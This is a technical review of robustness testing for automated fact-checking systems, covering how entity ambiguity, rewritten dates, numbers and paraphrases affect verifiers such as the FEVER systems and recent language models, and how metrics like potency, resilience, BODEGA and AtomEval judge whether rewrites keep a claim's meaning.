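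Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested ambiguous names on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, using 39,492 fact-checking claims. They took names shared by several entities from Wikidata and ranked the entities by Wikipedia page views. They then used templates to generate a true and a false claim for each fact. In one pair, the true claim is that Abe Lincoln played the trombone, which a musician of that name did, and the false claim is that he played the piano.

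The table gives the percentage of claims for which each retriever ranked the right page first. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers, programs that use the words around a name to decide which database entry it refers to.

| Retriever | People: best-known bearer | People: lesser-known bearers | Other entities: best-known bearer | Other entities: lesser-known bearers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
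| TF-IDF | 28.5 | 8.2 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Dense Passage Retrieval | 23.9 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 24.8 |
| BLINK | 64.4 | 49.0 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Bootleg | 43.0 | 28.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Every retriever did worse on entities that shared a name with a better-known one. A system that always returns the most popular page will often be right, so a high score on famous people can hide an inability to tell apart people with the same name. The claims contain enough information to identify who is meant. In a small study using questions about the same entities, participants chose the right page from three candidates almost every time, while the best retriever did so for about four fifths of the questions about people.

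Ambiguity did much less harm when the verifier had the right page. A BERT model trained on FEVER correctly labelled 77.7 per cent of the claims about people when given that page and 59.8 per cent when given 20 pages from BLINK, where guessing would score 50 per cent. With the right page, the model did better on lesser-known people than on famous ones.

Some of these claims probably test aliases too, since Chen and colleagues allowed any name listed in Wikidata. They give "The Big Cactus", a nickname for the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, as an example of an unrealistic result. But they do not report scores for such names separately.

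Language models can also be inconsistent about which entity a name refers to. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) prompted several models for facts about entities with names such as "Disney" and "Tesla", which may refer to a company or a person. It then prompted each model to confirm its own answers, and none confirmed all of them.

### Three ways to rewrite a date

For dates, Hidey and colleagues started from claims containing "in" followed by a date and applied three operations. With "in 2001", they work as follows:

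- Arithmetic gives "4 years before 2005".
- A range gives "before 2008".
- Verbalisation gives "in the first decade of the 21st century".

Of the three rewrites, only the arithmetic one keeps the meaning, while the other two are one-way. The table shows what happens to the claim that a film came out in 2001, depending on the film's actual release date.

| Real year | "in 2001" | "4 years before 2005" | "before 2008" | "in the first decade of the 21st century" |
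| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | true | true | true | true |
| 2003 | false | false | true | true |
| 1968 | false | false | true | false |
| 2012 | false | false | false | false |

*Bullitt* came out in 1968, so the claim "Bullitt came out in 2001" is REFUTED. Rewriting the claim as "Bullitt came out before 2008" makes it true, so the same evidence sentence now supports it.

Some false claims are still false after the change. In the published example, the claim that Lady Gaga's album *Artpop* was a number-one record "in 2009" is changed to "before 2010", which is also false because she only began planning the album in 2011.

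The average error was 59 per cent on 49 SUPPORTED claims, 80 per cent on 129 REFUTED claims and 46 per cent on 80 NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The first figure is the easiest to interpret, because all three operations keep a true claim true. The second could be too high if some REFUTED labels were out of date. Annotators for the competition accepted 81.44 per cent of the team's claims across all types, but there is no separate figure for dates. There is also no separate error rate for each operation, so it is unclear whether verifiers failed on "4 years before 2005", where the meaning is unchanged, or mainly on the ranges.

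### Comparing dates by rule

Hidey and colleagues' newer verifier handles dates with a rule instead of the neural network. A program breaks the claim and the selected sentences into short statements, each with a verb and its related phrases, and drops those without a date. If several sentences qualify, it uses the one the verifier ranked highest. Depending on the claim's wording, it then checks whether the date in the evidence falls between two dates, adds or subtracts the stated number of years, or compares the two dates directly. For a claim that Latvia was a Soviet republic "3 years after 2009", the program calculates 2012, compares it with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, and labels the claim REFUTED.

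On the rewritten dates in the development set, the newer verifier's FEVER score was 42.25 per cent, compared with 27.46 for the older one. Its label accuracy was 53.52 per cent, compared with 30.99. Evidence recall was 79.59 per cent for both, so the older verifier found the evidence for most of these claims but misjudged it.

The two verifiers differ in more than the date rule, so other changes may account for some of the gain. A separate experiment removed only the rule from the newer verifier and tested it on all 1,174 development claims from the competition. Recall stayed the same, but label accuracy fell by 2.99 points and the FEVER score by 1.45. These drops look small because most of the claims had no rewritten date, but they amount to 35 correct labels and 17 successes on the FEVER score. The gains on rewritten dates are consistent with a set of 142 claims, which would make them 32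 labels and 21 successes. The rule could also have affected other claims with dates, but it probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Even with the rule, the verifier mislabelled almost half of the rewritten dates. A likely difficulty is that the date in a sentence may belong to a different event from the one in the claim. For *Artpop*, the evidence says that planning began in 2011. Comparing 2011 with "before 2010" gives the right answer, REFUTED. But if the claim said "before 2012", the same comparison would give SUPPORTED, which is wrong because the album came out in 2013.

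A verifier also has to find the dates before it can compare them. Hidey and colleagues wrote 55 harder claims that relate two events, such as one that the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. These claims were new rather than rewritten from existing ones. The newer verifier found all the evidence for only 13.79 per cent of the claims that needed it, and its FEVER score was zero.

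### Numbers as words, approximations and ranges

The 2018 systems had similar trouble with numbers. Enhanced ESIM failed to reject the claim that a resting heart beats about 22 times a minute, although the evidence was the same sentence with 72 in place of 22. Hanselowski and colleagues explain that the word vectors for different numbers were too similar for the network to distinguish them.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested newer language models on real claims about quantities, collected from fact-checking organisations. The models received evidence with each claim and had to answer "true" or "false". Three of the edits leave true claims true:

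- **Numbers as words.** "12" becomes "twelve".
- **Approximation.** "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars".
- **Range.** "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent".

The researchers checked the edited claims by hand and removed invalid ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy on true claims when the prompt contained no examples. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

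| Model | Original | Numbers as words | Approximation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81.7 | 82.6 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 87.4 | 84.6 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4 | 85.9 | 73.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 86.0 | 85.0 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 93.0 | 81.2 | 79.8 |
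| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.2 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| o3, with reasoning | 75.8 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.5 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 61.7 |

Writing numbers as words changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +7.6 points, and seven of the eleven configurations did slightly better. Writing them as ranges lowered accuracy by 38.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.7 for GPT-4o, but only 2.8 for GPT-5. The abstract of *NumPert* reports accuracy drops of up to 62 per cent, but that figure is for edits that change a claim's meaning and therefore its label, such as making a percentage negative.

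Small differences in the table mean little because the columns contain different claims. Of the 260 true claims, only 213 had a number that could be written as a word, 170 had one that could be approximated, and 188 had one that could become a range. The original scores for the OpenAI and Gemini models are consistent with the full 260 claims, so GPT-4o-mini's apparent gain of 7.6 points could come entirely from the removal of 47 claims. The original scores for Llama, and for DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning, are consistent with the same 213 claims used in the next column, so that comparison is fairer. After the edit, Llama got two fewer claims right and DeepSeek-R1 got two more.

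Only 188 of the 260 original claims became ranges, but this difference cannot explain Gemini's low accuracy on ranges. Gemini mislabelled 45 of the 260 originals. Even if all 45 were among the 188, its accuracy on those originals would have been 76 per cent, 32 points higher than on the ranges.

### Does a range keep the meaning?

Replacing an exact number with a range is a one-way rewrite, like replacing a date with "before 2008", because the original claim implies the new one but not the reverse. A true claim therefore stays true, and a model that reads the evidence and compares the numbers should accept it, so by that standard Gemini's errors are real.

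In ordinary usage, a range often suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact figure or that the figure varies. "The journey takes between 20 and 30 minutes" implies that some journeys take longer than others, which "the journey takes 25 minutes" does not. A fact-checker who knows the exact figure might therefore call a range misleading. Some of the models' rejections may come from this stricter standard rather than bad arithmetic.

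Gemini's other results fit that explanation. When the prompt included two ordinary examples, one true and one false, its loss on ranges shrank from 38.8 to 14.3 points. Neither example contained a range, so they could not have taught it to compare a number with an interval, but they may have changed how strict it was. The same examples made little difference for GPT-4o, whose loss went from 24.7 to 22.7 points.

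Reasoning before answering also reduced the losses. On ranges, Qwen3's loss fell from 22.1 points to 7.8, and Gemini's fell from 38.8 to 9.8. Gemini's loss shrank partly because reasoning made it reject more of the original true claims, which lowered its initial accuracy. But its accuracy on the ranges also rose by almost 18 points.

Approximations are harder to classify, because "about" has no fixed limits. Few people would object to "about 1000 dollars" for 1,025. But Aarnes and Setty rounded dates to the nearest decade, which would turn "Bullitt came out in 1968" into "Bullitt came out in about 1970". Many readers would call that wrong, and a model that gave the same verdict would be counted as failing.

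Of these edits, writing a number as a word most clearly preserves the meaning, and it did almost no damage to the verifiers' performance. This agrees with Mamta and Cocarascu's test of the same edit on FEVER claims, if we set aside an unexplained drop common to all their edits and compare the smaller differences that remain. The large losses came from edits that made the claim less precise.

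## Testing whether a rewrite kept the claim's meaning

An edit that makes a claim less precise can also make it true. *Danger UXB* is a British television series from 1979, so the FEVER claim "Danger UXB is a desk" has the label REFUTED. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4.1 to rewrite this claim by removing or weakening its details. The model wrote "Danger UXB is a television series", and the verifier stopped answering REFUTED. Testers usually count this as a successful attack because they keep the original label, even though the new sentence is true and the verifier was right to stop answering REFUTED.

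If a rewrite changes a claim's meaning so that the original label no longer applies, the test counts a correct verdict as an error and the outdated verdict as correct. Researchers can estimate how many of an attack's rewrites are faulty and lower its score accordingly, or they can check each successful rewrite separately.

### Potency and resilience

Thorne and colleagues proposed a way of lowering the score in November 2019, when they compared the attacks on the six FEVER systems. Let $S$ be the set of verifiers and $f_{s,a}$ the FEVER score of verifier $s$ on the claims from attack $a$, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The raw potency of the attack is the average error it produces:

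$$\text{raw potency}(a) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(1 - f_{s,a}\big)$$

The correct rate $c_a$ is the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, rightly labelled and within the task's rules. Potency is the product of the two:

$$\text{potency}(a) = c_a \times \text{raw potency}(a)$$

An attack that makes verifiers fail on 60 per cent of its claims therefore has a potency of 54 per cent if 90 per cent of the claims are correct, and 30 per cent if 50 per cent are. The table gives the full comparison in per cent, with each row based on 1,000 claims divided equally among the three labels.

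| Attack | Raw potency | Correct rate | Potency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| None (unmodified claims) | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| Learned rules, from 9,999 claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| Learned rules, from 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| Learned rules, from film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| WordNet synonyms and back-translation | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

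The WordNet attack has the highest raw potency but the lowest potency once the correct rate is counted. The hand-written rules then rank first, but 42 of the 61 rules negate the claim, so their 63.16 per cent is not the error on meaning-preserving rewrites. Thorne and Vlachos's March 2019 results allow a closer estimate because they list the meaning-preserving rules separately. Averaged over the same six systems, the error measured by FEVER score was 43.5 per cent on the original claims and 61.0 per cent on their meaning-preserving rewrites. Leaving out the negations therefore changes the result less than one might expect.

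Unmodified claims have a higher potency than any set of learned rules because potency counts every error, including those the verifiers made before any rewording. Unmodified claims score 43 per cent because the two baselines fail on most ordinary claims and few of these claims are faulty. The learned rules caused more errors than unmodified claims did, but lost over a third of their score to their low correct rate. Potency is useful for ranking entries in a competition, where a careless attacker should not win, but the size of the effect is easier to see by comparing the error before and after rewriting.

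A second formula scores the verifiers. If $A$ is the set of attacks, then

$$\text{resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a\, f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

This is an average of the verifier's FEVER scores, weighted towards attacks with more correct claims. The table shows it as a percentage, along with the FEVER scores for the hand-written rules and the WordNet attack. The "before rules" column is for the original claims that the rules rewrote.

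| System | FEVER score, before rules | FEVER score, after rules | FEVER score, WordNet | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 73.87 | 56.36 | 44.24 | 58.66 |
| NSMN | 68.77 | 48.85 | 39.44 | 51.09 |
| HexaF | 67.37 | 45.25 | 35.64 | 50.06 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 62.76 | 31.53 | 38.24 | 43.98 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 32.83 | 20.72 | 27.83 | 26.86 |
| TF-IDF + Decomposable Attention | 27.73 | 18.32 | 20.72 | 22.28 |

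The Transformer system came fourth of these in the 2018 competition but has the highest resilience, partly because it often defaults to NOT ENOUGH INFO, which needs no evidence. Resilience also depends on the choice of attacks. Three of the five sets of claims come from learned rules, and together they make up 58 per cent of the weight. If only the set from the longest run counted, the four best systems would each lose 4 to 6 points of resilience, though the order would stay the same.

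For every system, resilience differs by less than 1.5 points from a plain average of the five scores, so the weights have little effect. Giving an attack less weight also does not remove its faulty claims, so a verifier still loses resilience when it correctly accepts a claim that the rewrite made true.

### How much a correct rate can tell

Multiplying the average error by the correct rate gives the right answer only if verifiers fail equally often on correct and faulty rewrites. Let $e$ be the overall error, $c$ the correct rate, $g$ the error on correct rewrites and $b$ the error on faulty ones. Then

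$$e = c\,g + (1-c)\,b$$

A tester wants to know $g$, the share of correct rewrites that the verifier misjudges. Potency is $c \times e$, where $c$ is the share of rewrites that are correct and $e$ is the share of all rewrites that are misjudged. However, the share of all rewrites that are both correct and misjudged is $c \times g$. The two products are equal only when $g = e$, which also makes $b$, the share of incorrect rewrites that are misjudged, equal to $g$.

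There is little reason to expect this. If a rewrite has become true but still carries the label REFUTED, a good verifier will nearly always be marked wrong on it, so $b$ will be high and potency will overstate the attack's strength. If a rewrite is merely ungrammatical, $b$ may be close to $g$. The correct rate combines both kinds of fault. Many of the faulty WordNet rewrites were intelligible sentences with bad grammar, so verifiers may have been wrong about some of them.

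Even without knowing $b$, one can work out limits for $g$, because $b$ must lie between 0 and 1. Setting $b$ to 1 blames the faulty rewrites for as many errors as possible, and setting it to 0 blames them for none:

$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{e-(1-c)}{c}\Big) \;\le\; g \;\le\; \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{e}{c}\Big)$$

For the hand-written rules, $e$ is 0.6316 and $c$ is 0.895. The lower limit is (0.6316 − 0.105) / 0.895, or 59 per cent, and the upper limit is 0.6316 / 0.895, or 71 per cent. The same calculation for every attack gives these ranges:

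| Attack | Possible error on correct claims (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 59–71 |
| None (unmodified claims) | 43–46 |
| Learned rules, from 9,999 claims | 33–93 |
| Learned rules, from 1,000 claims | 16–98 |
| Learned rules, from film reviews | 0–95 |
| WordNet synonyms and back-translation | 0–100 |

The range for the hand-written rules lies entirely above the one for unmodified claims, so faulty rewrites cannot explain the whole effect. For the learned rules, the data are consistent with a large effect, no effect, or claims becoming easier to verify. The WordNet result gives no information about correct rewrites, and its potency of 22.32 depends on a guess about $b$. If verifiers failed on 60 per cent of the faulty WordNet claims, they failed on 77 per cent of the correct ones, but only on 38 per cent if they failed on 80 per cent of the faulty ones. For the hand-written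 rules, the same change in $b$ lowers the failure rate on correct claims only from 64 to 61 per cent.

The correct rates are estimates, since Thorne and colleagues inspected only about 100 claims for each attack, so a measured rate of 89.5 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 82 and 94. At 82 per cent, the range for the rules would widen to 55–77. The true correct rate for unmodified claims could be as low as about 92 per cent, which would widen their range to 40–49. The two ranges still would not overlap. The correct rate of 97 per cent for unmodified claims also fits an older check by Thorne and colleagues, which found that about 3 per cent of a sample of FEVER claims were badly written and only 4 of 227 had the wrong label.

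The same test can be applied to the meaning-preserving rules. Of the 300 claims inspected in March 2019, 30 were faulty and about 180 probably came from these rules. In the worst case, all 30 faulty claims were among the 180, so 83 per cent of the 180 were correct. The 2018 systems' error rate on correct rewrites would then be at least 53 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent on the original claims. So changes of voice and word order probably did mislead these systems, unless the originals behind the correct rewrites were unusually hard.

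A better remedy is to measure the error on correct claims directly, as Thorne and Vlachos originally planned. In March 2019, they defined potency as the average error on accepted claims only, and "adjusted potency" as that error multiplied by the acceptance rate. This product is exactly $c \times g$ and doesn't depend on any assumption about $b$. But someone has to judge every claim to calculate it, and they had inspected only 300 of their 1,000, so they called their adjusted figure an estimate. The November 2019 definition uses the error on all claims, which takes much less work to obtain.

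The organisers of the FEVER2.0 competition judged whether each claim the breakers submitted was correct, and Thorne and colleagues left out the incorrect ones when they broke down the results by type of attack. On 71 correct word replacements, the eight competing verifiers had an average FEVER score of 28.87 per cent. Mislabelled claims could have lowered that score only if the organisers missed them.

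### What annotators see and what they are asked

A correct rate depends on what annotators are asked. Thorne and colleagues checked whether a claim was grammatical and whether its label fitted the evidence, but not whether the claim kept its original meaning. If a program changed "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" to "Bullitt is a movie directed by Steve McQueen", the new claim would pass because it is grammatical and the evidence still refutes it, even though it names a different director.

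If a rewrite changes the facts in a claim but the correct answer is still REFUTED, a verifier that gives a different answer has made a real error. But the error isn't evidence that the change of wording caused it, because the facts changed too. This matters if the test is meant to measure the effect of wording alone.

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, the annotator saw each rewritten claim and the evidence, but not the original claim. Hiding the original prevents an annotator from reading its meaning into a vague rewrite. Among the persuasion techniques the researchers kept after this check, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the rewrites changed from true to false or the reverse. This is a sound check on the true-or-false label, but an annotator who never sees the original cannot tell whether the rewrite still makes the same claim.

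Raters who see both the original and the rewrite can compare their meanings, but the wording of the question can bias their answers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking people to rate how similar two sentences are, because they tend to call sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. A synonym attack leaves most words in place. The researchers instead asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning" and highlighted the characters that differed.

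Careful annotators can still disagree. When four researchers compared scientific claims with their rewrites for Wu and colleagues, the share they judged consistent ranged from 74.5 per cent, for rewrites meant to impress reviewers, to 90 per cent, for claims with one decorative word added. Their agreement was only 0.25 on the kappa scale, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

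Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two annotators each accept 82 per cent of the rewrites at random, they will agree on about 70 per cent. A kappa of 0.25 then corresponds to agreement on about 78 per cent, so kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree. Another measure, AC1, is less sensitive to one answer being much more common than the other, and it was 0.71.

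Both numbers come from the same judgements. The annotators agreed that most rewrites kept the meaning but often disagreed about which ones did not. The average share of rewrites judged correct can therefore be fairly reliable even when the verdict on a particular rewrite is not. This is a problem for any method that removes faulty rewrites one at a time, because two careful people might remove different ones.

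### Why similarity scores are a poor filter

Many studies of attacks use an automatic similarity score instead of human judges. One such measure is the BODEGA score, from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). For each original text $x$ and its rewrite $x'$, the program multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con}(x,x') \times \text{Sem}(x,x') \times \text{Char}(x,x')$$

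Con is 1 if the rewrite changed the model's decision and 0 otherwise. Sem is a trained model's estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning. Char is the share of the text that stayed the same, based on the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The overall score is the average over all the texts.

BODEGA avoids the assumption behind potency by multiplying success and similarity for each rewrite before averaging. Suppose half of an attack's rewrites are perfect and half are worthless, and the verifier fails on half of all the rewrites. Multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent whichever rewrites it fails on. Multiplying for each rewrite first gives 50 per cent if the verifier fails only on the perfect ones, and 0 if it fails only on the worthless ones.

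The test's weak point is its similarity score, which can be high even when the meaning changes. The FEVER claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" is false because the film is from 2007. Changing "2010" to "2007" makes the claim true but alters only two characters, so the rewrite scores about 0.96 for Char. Reordering the sentence without changing its meaning would score much lower.

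The estimate of meaning can also be insensitive. For the 2024 round of a competition on such attacks, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, let a word-replacement program use substitutes less closely related to the original word. On a fact-checking dataset, the program's success rate against one model rose from 79 to 84 per cent, while the average Sem score of the successful rewrites stayed at 0.73. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) mentions that automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgement in that competition, and uses human annotators for this reason.

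Similarity scores can also reject good rewrites. In the study of persuasive wording, a false claim became the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The slogan was still false, but it scored only 0.45 for similarity. A cut-off strict enough to catch a changed date would remove many such rewrites.

### Checking one fact at a time

Cen and colleagues built AtomEval to catch changes that similarity scores miss. It is a program that breaks a claim into small statements, which they call atoms, and looks for each of them in the rewrite. It works as follows:

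1. A language model trained for the task splits the claim into atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities, places and the words "not" and "only". The *Reign Over Me* claim contains the film, the relation "is", the object "American film" and the modifier "made in 2010".
2. The program does the same with the rewrite.
3. A natural language inference model checks whether the rewrite implies each atom of the original. Fixed rules also compare dates, quantities and words such as "only".
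4. The rewrite passes if every original atom survives. If one is missing or changed, it fails.

The test requires the rewrite to imply the original claim, but not the reverse. This is enough to preserve the label here because Cen and colleagues used only REFUTED claims. It would not be enough for SUPPORTED claims.

For claims the verifier first labelled correctly, the attack success rate is normally the share of rewrites that make it give a wrong label. Cen and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts a rewrite as a success only if it also passes the test. Like BODEGA, this rate combines success and validity for each rewrite, but validity here is a yes-or-no answer about particular facts.

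The researchers had GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B rewrite each of 400 false FEVER claims in five ways. Four deliberately leave out facts, add them, mix them or make the claim more complex. The fifth, a conversational or lexical rewording, comes closest to preserving the claim's meaning. The two verifiers, one built on Gemma 7B and one on BERT, received fixed evidence with every claim. The table shows the results for the rewordings, in per cent.

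| Rewriter | Verifier | Attack success rate | Success rate, valid rewrites only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemma | 17.07 | 2.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | BERT | 12.69 | 10.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemma | 40.53 | 4.80 |
| Mistral-7B | BERT | 25.68 | 9.67 |

Gemma is easier to fool than BERT by the ordinary success rate, but BERT is easier to fool when only valid rewrites count. The ranking changes because many rewrites corrected the false claim, and Gemma looked worse because it was better at recognizing true statements. For example, Mistral turned the desk claim into "Danger UXB's actually a telly show, mate", which counted as a successful attack although it is true. Of the 55 invalid GPT-4.1 rewordings that changed Gemma's answer, 45 added facts that the evidence supports. Only 8 invalid GPT-4.1 rewordings changed BERT's answer.

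The rewriting models may have corrected so many claims because their input included the evidence. A person repeating a rumour, or a program told only to paraphrase it, would have less opportunity to correct it. The proportion of invalid rewrites in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to paraphrasing in general.

A similarity filter would have missed nearly all of these changes in meaning. GPT-4.1's rewordings changed Gemma's answer in 64 cases. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.65 removed one of them, while AtomEval removed 55. AtomEval made the largest difference for the attack that leaves out facts. With Mistral as the rewriter, that attack succeeded against Gemma on 78.40 per cent of the claims, but on only 0.27 per cent (one claim out of 375) when the rewrite also had to be valid.

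### Mistakes in the automatic check

To test AtomEval, Cen and colleagues had two experts judge 400 of the rewrites. The experts agreed well before discussing their differences (kappa = 0.84). Their agreement was much higher than in the study of scientific claims, probably because many of these rewrites were plainly wrong and the two answers were split more evenly.

The published accuracy figures imply that the experts accepted 180 of the 400 rewrites and the program accepted 210. Both accepted 170, so the program accepted 40 faulty rewrites and rejected 10 good ones. Without splitting claims into atoms, the program accepted 278 rewrites, and its agreement with the experts fell from 87.5 to 69.5 per cent.

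These errors are too small to overturn the main result. When Mistral reworded claims to fool Gemma, 18 of the 152 successful rewrites passed the check. If the program made mistakes as often here as in the experts' sample, about 22 would actually be valid, or 6 per cent of the claims instead of 4.8. Both figures are far below the 40.5 per cent success rate before the check. However, the program could make more mistakes on rewrites that fool a verifier, because it relies partly on an inference model similar to the verifier's.

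The rule is sometimes stricter than necessary. GPT-4.1 reworded the desk claim as "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture". AtomEval rejects this rewrite because a piece of furniture need not be a desk. But the new claim is also false, so REFUTED is still the right label, and a verifier that accepted the claim would be wrong. This verifier did not accept it, but if it had accepted other weakened claims that were still false, AtomEval would not have counted those errors.

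In other cases the rule is too lenient. One rewrite that passed and fooled the verifier describes Danger UXB as a type of desk that "shares its name with a well-known British television series". It still implies the original atom, that something called Danger UXB is a desk, but it is now about something other than the series, so a Wikipedia sentence about the series no longer refutes it. The rule "There exists a Y called X" can cause the same problem. The Danger UXB rewrite came from the attack that makes claims more complex, where GPT-4.1 fooled BERT on 57.10 per cent of claims, and on 51.66 per cent with rewrites that passed. Some of those passes may be equally doubtful. Almost three quarters of them added facts that the evidence did not support, so the added facts rather than the wording may have caused many of the errors.

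Cen and colleagues also tried repairing faulty rewrites. They took 40 that had led a verifier to a wrong answer but failed the check, 20 for each verifier, and had GPT-4.1 restore the missing or altered facts with as few other changes as possible. All 40 then passed the check, but only 9 still led to a wrong answer, 7 from BERT and 2 from Gemma. Restoring the facts corrected the verifier's answer on the other 31.

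## Whether evidence retrieval or the verdict fails

Cen and colleagues gave their verifiers fixed evidence, so every wrong answer came from the verdict step. A complete verifier can also fail earlier, if the new wording leads its search to the wrong page. Both failures can produce the same wrong label, but misreading the right sentence calls for a better verdict model, while failing to find it calls for better search.

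### Two measurements

To find which stage fails, a tester can first compare evidence recall on the original claims and their rewrites. If recall is lower on the rewrites, they have probably damaged retrieval. The tester then gives the verdict step oracle evidence for both versions. This bypasses retrieval, so any drop in accuracy on the rewrites comes from the verdict step.

For the *Bullitt* claim, the oracle evidence is the sentence that names Peter Yates as the director. Suppose a verdict model receives this sentence and labels "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" REFUTED, but labels "There exists a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" SUPPORTED. The evidence was the same both times, so the verdict step caused the error.

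Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO have no correct evidence to give the model. For these claims, Thorne and Vlachos supplied sentences from the Wikipedia page with the closest TF-IDF match, so the model still had to determine that sentences on a related subject neither supported nor refuted the claim.

### The 2018 systems

Thorne and colleagues made both measurements in November 2019 with their 61 hand-written rules. The table gives their results in per cent, pooled across the 19 rules that preserve the claim's meaning and the 42 that negate it.

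| System | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle + Decomposable Attention | – | – | 82.38 | 62.56 |
| Oracle + ESIM | – | – | 83.58 | 60.66 |
| TF-IDF + Decomposable Attention | 45.50 | 39.20 | 46.49 | 37.44 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 45.50 | 39.20 | 49.75 | 37.34 |
| NSMN | 78.07 | 71.62 | 70.27 | 50.35 |
| HexaF | 80.78 | 75.98 | 74.67 | 51.35 |
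| Enhanced ESIM | 86.04 | 80.93 | 67.56 | 36.84 |
| Transformer | 71.47 | 50.00 | 75.58 | 57.26 |

Recall fell by only about 5 to 6 points for the systems other than the Transformer. TF-IDF and keyword search largely ignore word order, and the rules mostly rearranged words and added common ones. The rewritten *Bullitt* claim keeps every word of the original except "is", so a search for it should return much the same pages. The added words, such as "exists" and "called", may account for the small loss.

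Accuracy fell much further than evidence recall. Enhanced ESIM still found the evidence for 81 per cent of the rewritten claims that needed it, but labelled only 37 per cent of all rewritten claims correctly. Even if every claim that lost its evidence also lost its correct label, the drop in recall would explain only about a sixth of the system's 31-point loss in accuracy. The share is about a fifth for HexaF and about a third for NSMN.

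Oracle evidence shows more directly that the verdict step failed, but Thorne and colleagues supplied it only to the two baseline networks, which lost 20 and 23 points. Negations caused much of that loss, since the same two networks lost 12 and 16 points under the meaning-preserving rules of March 2019. Thorne and Vlachos report recall separately for the meaning-preserving rules for only two systems. After these rewrites, Enhanced ESIM's recall was 86.37 per cent, and the Transformer system's had fallen by 23.17 points. The pooled figures from the same experiment are similar, at 86.66 per cent and 20.23 points, so the negations made little difference to these two systems' recall.

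### The Transformer system's missing evidence

The Transformer system's recall fell from 71.47 to 50.00 per cent, although it also finds pages with TF-IDF. The difference comes from how it chooses sentences. Its entailment classifier judges each sentence separately, and the system returns as evidence only those the classifier labels as supporting or refuting the claim.

If unfamiliar wording makes the classifier label the sentence about Yates as NOT ENOUGH INFO, the system does not return that sentence. Its verdict is also NOT ENOUGH INFO unless it accepts another sentence. One misjudgement therefore lowers both recall and accuracy. A tester who looked only at recall would wrongly blame the page search.

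The system's precision, the share of returned sentences that were correct evidence, supports this explanation. It rose from 95.42 to 97.93 per cent after the rewrite. The classifier accepted fewer of the correct sentences, but almost all the sentences it accepted were correct. A search that went to the wrong pages would more likely have returned wrong sentences.

### Why the drop can look smaller in a full pipeline

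The Decomposable Attention network lost 19.82 points with oracle evidence but only 9.05 when TF-IDF supplied the evidence. ESIM lost 22.92 points with oracle evidence and 12.41 with TF-IDF. Imperfect retrieval makes these networks look more robust than they are.

Let $r$ be the share of claims for which the system finds the right evidence, $a$ its accuracy on those claims, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

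$$A = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose rewriting lowers $a$ from 80 to 60 per cent, while $b$ stays at 33 per cent because the system is guessing. With oracle evidence, $r$ is 1 and the loss is 20 points. If the search finds the evidence for only half the claims, accuracy falls from 57 to 47 per cent, a loss of 10 points. The loss is smaller even though the verdict model is just as sensitive to wording, because the model was already wrong about many claims for lack of evidence, and rewriting those claims cannot lower accuracy further.

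Better search can therefore make a verifier look more fragile. If the search in this example found the evidence for 90 per cent of claims, rewriting the claims would lower accuracy from 75 to 57 per cent. The system would do better on both the original and the rewritten claims, but the drop in accuracy between them would grow from 10 points to 18.

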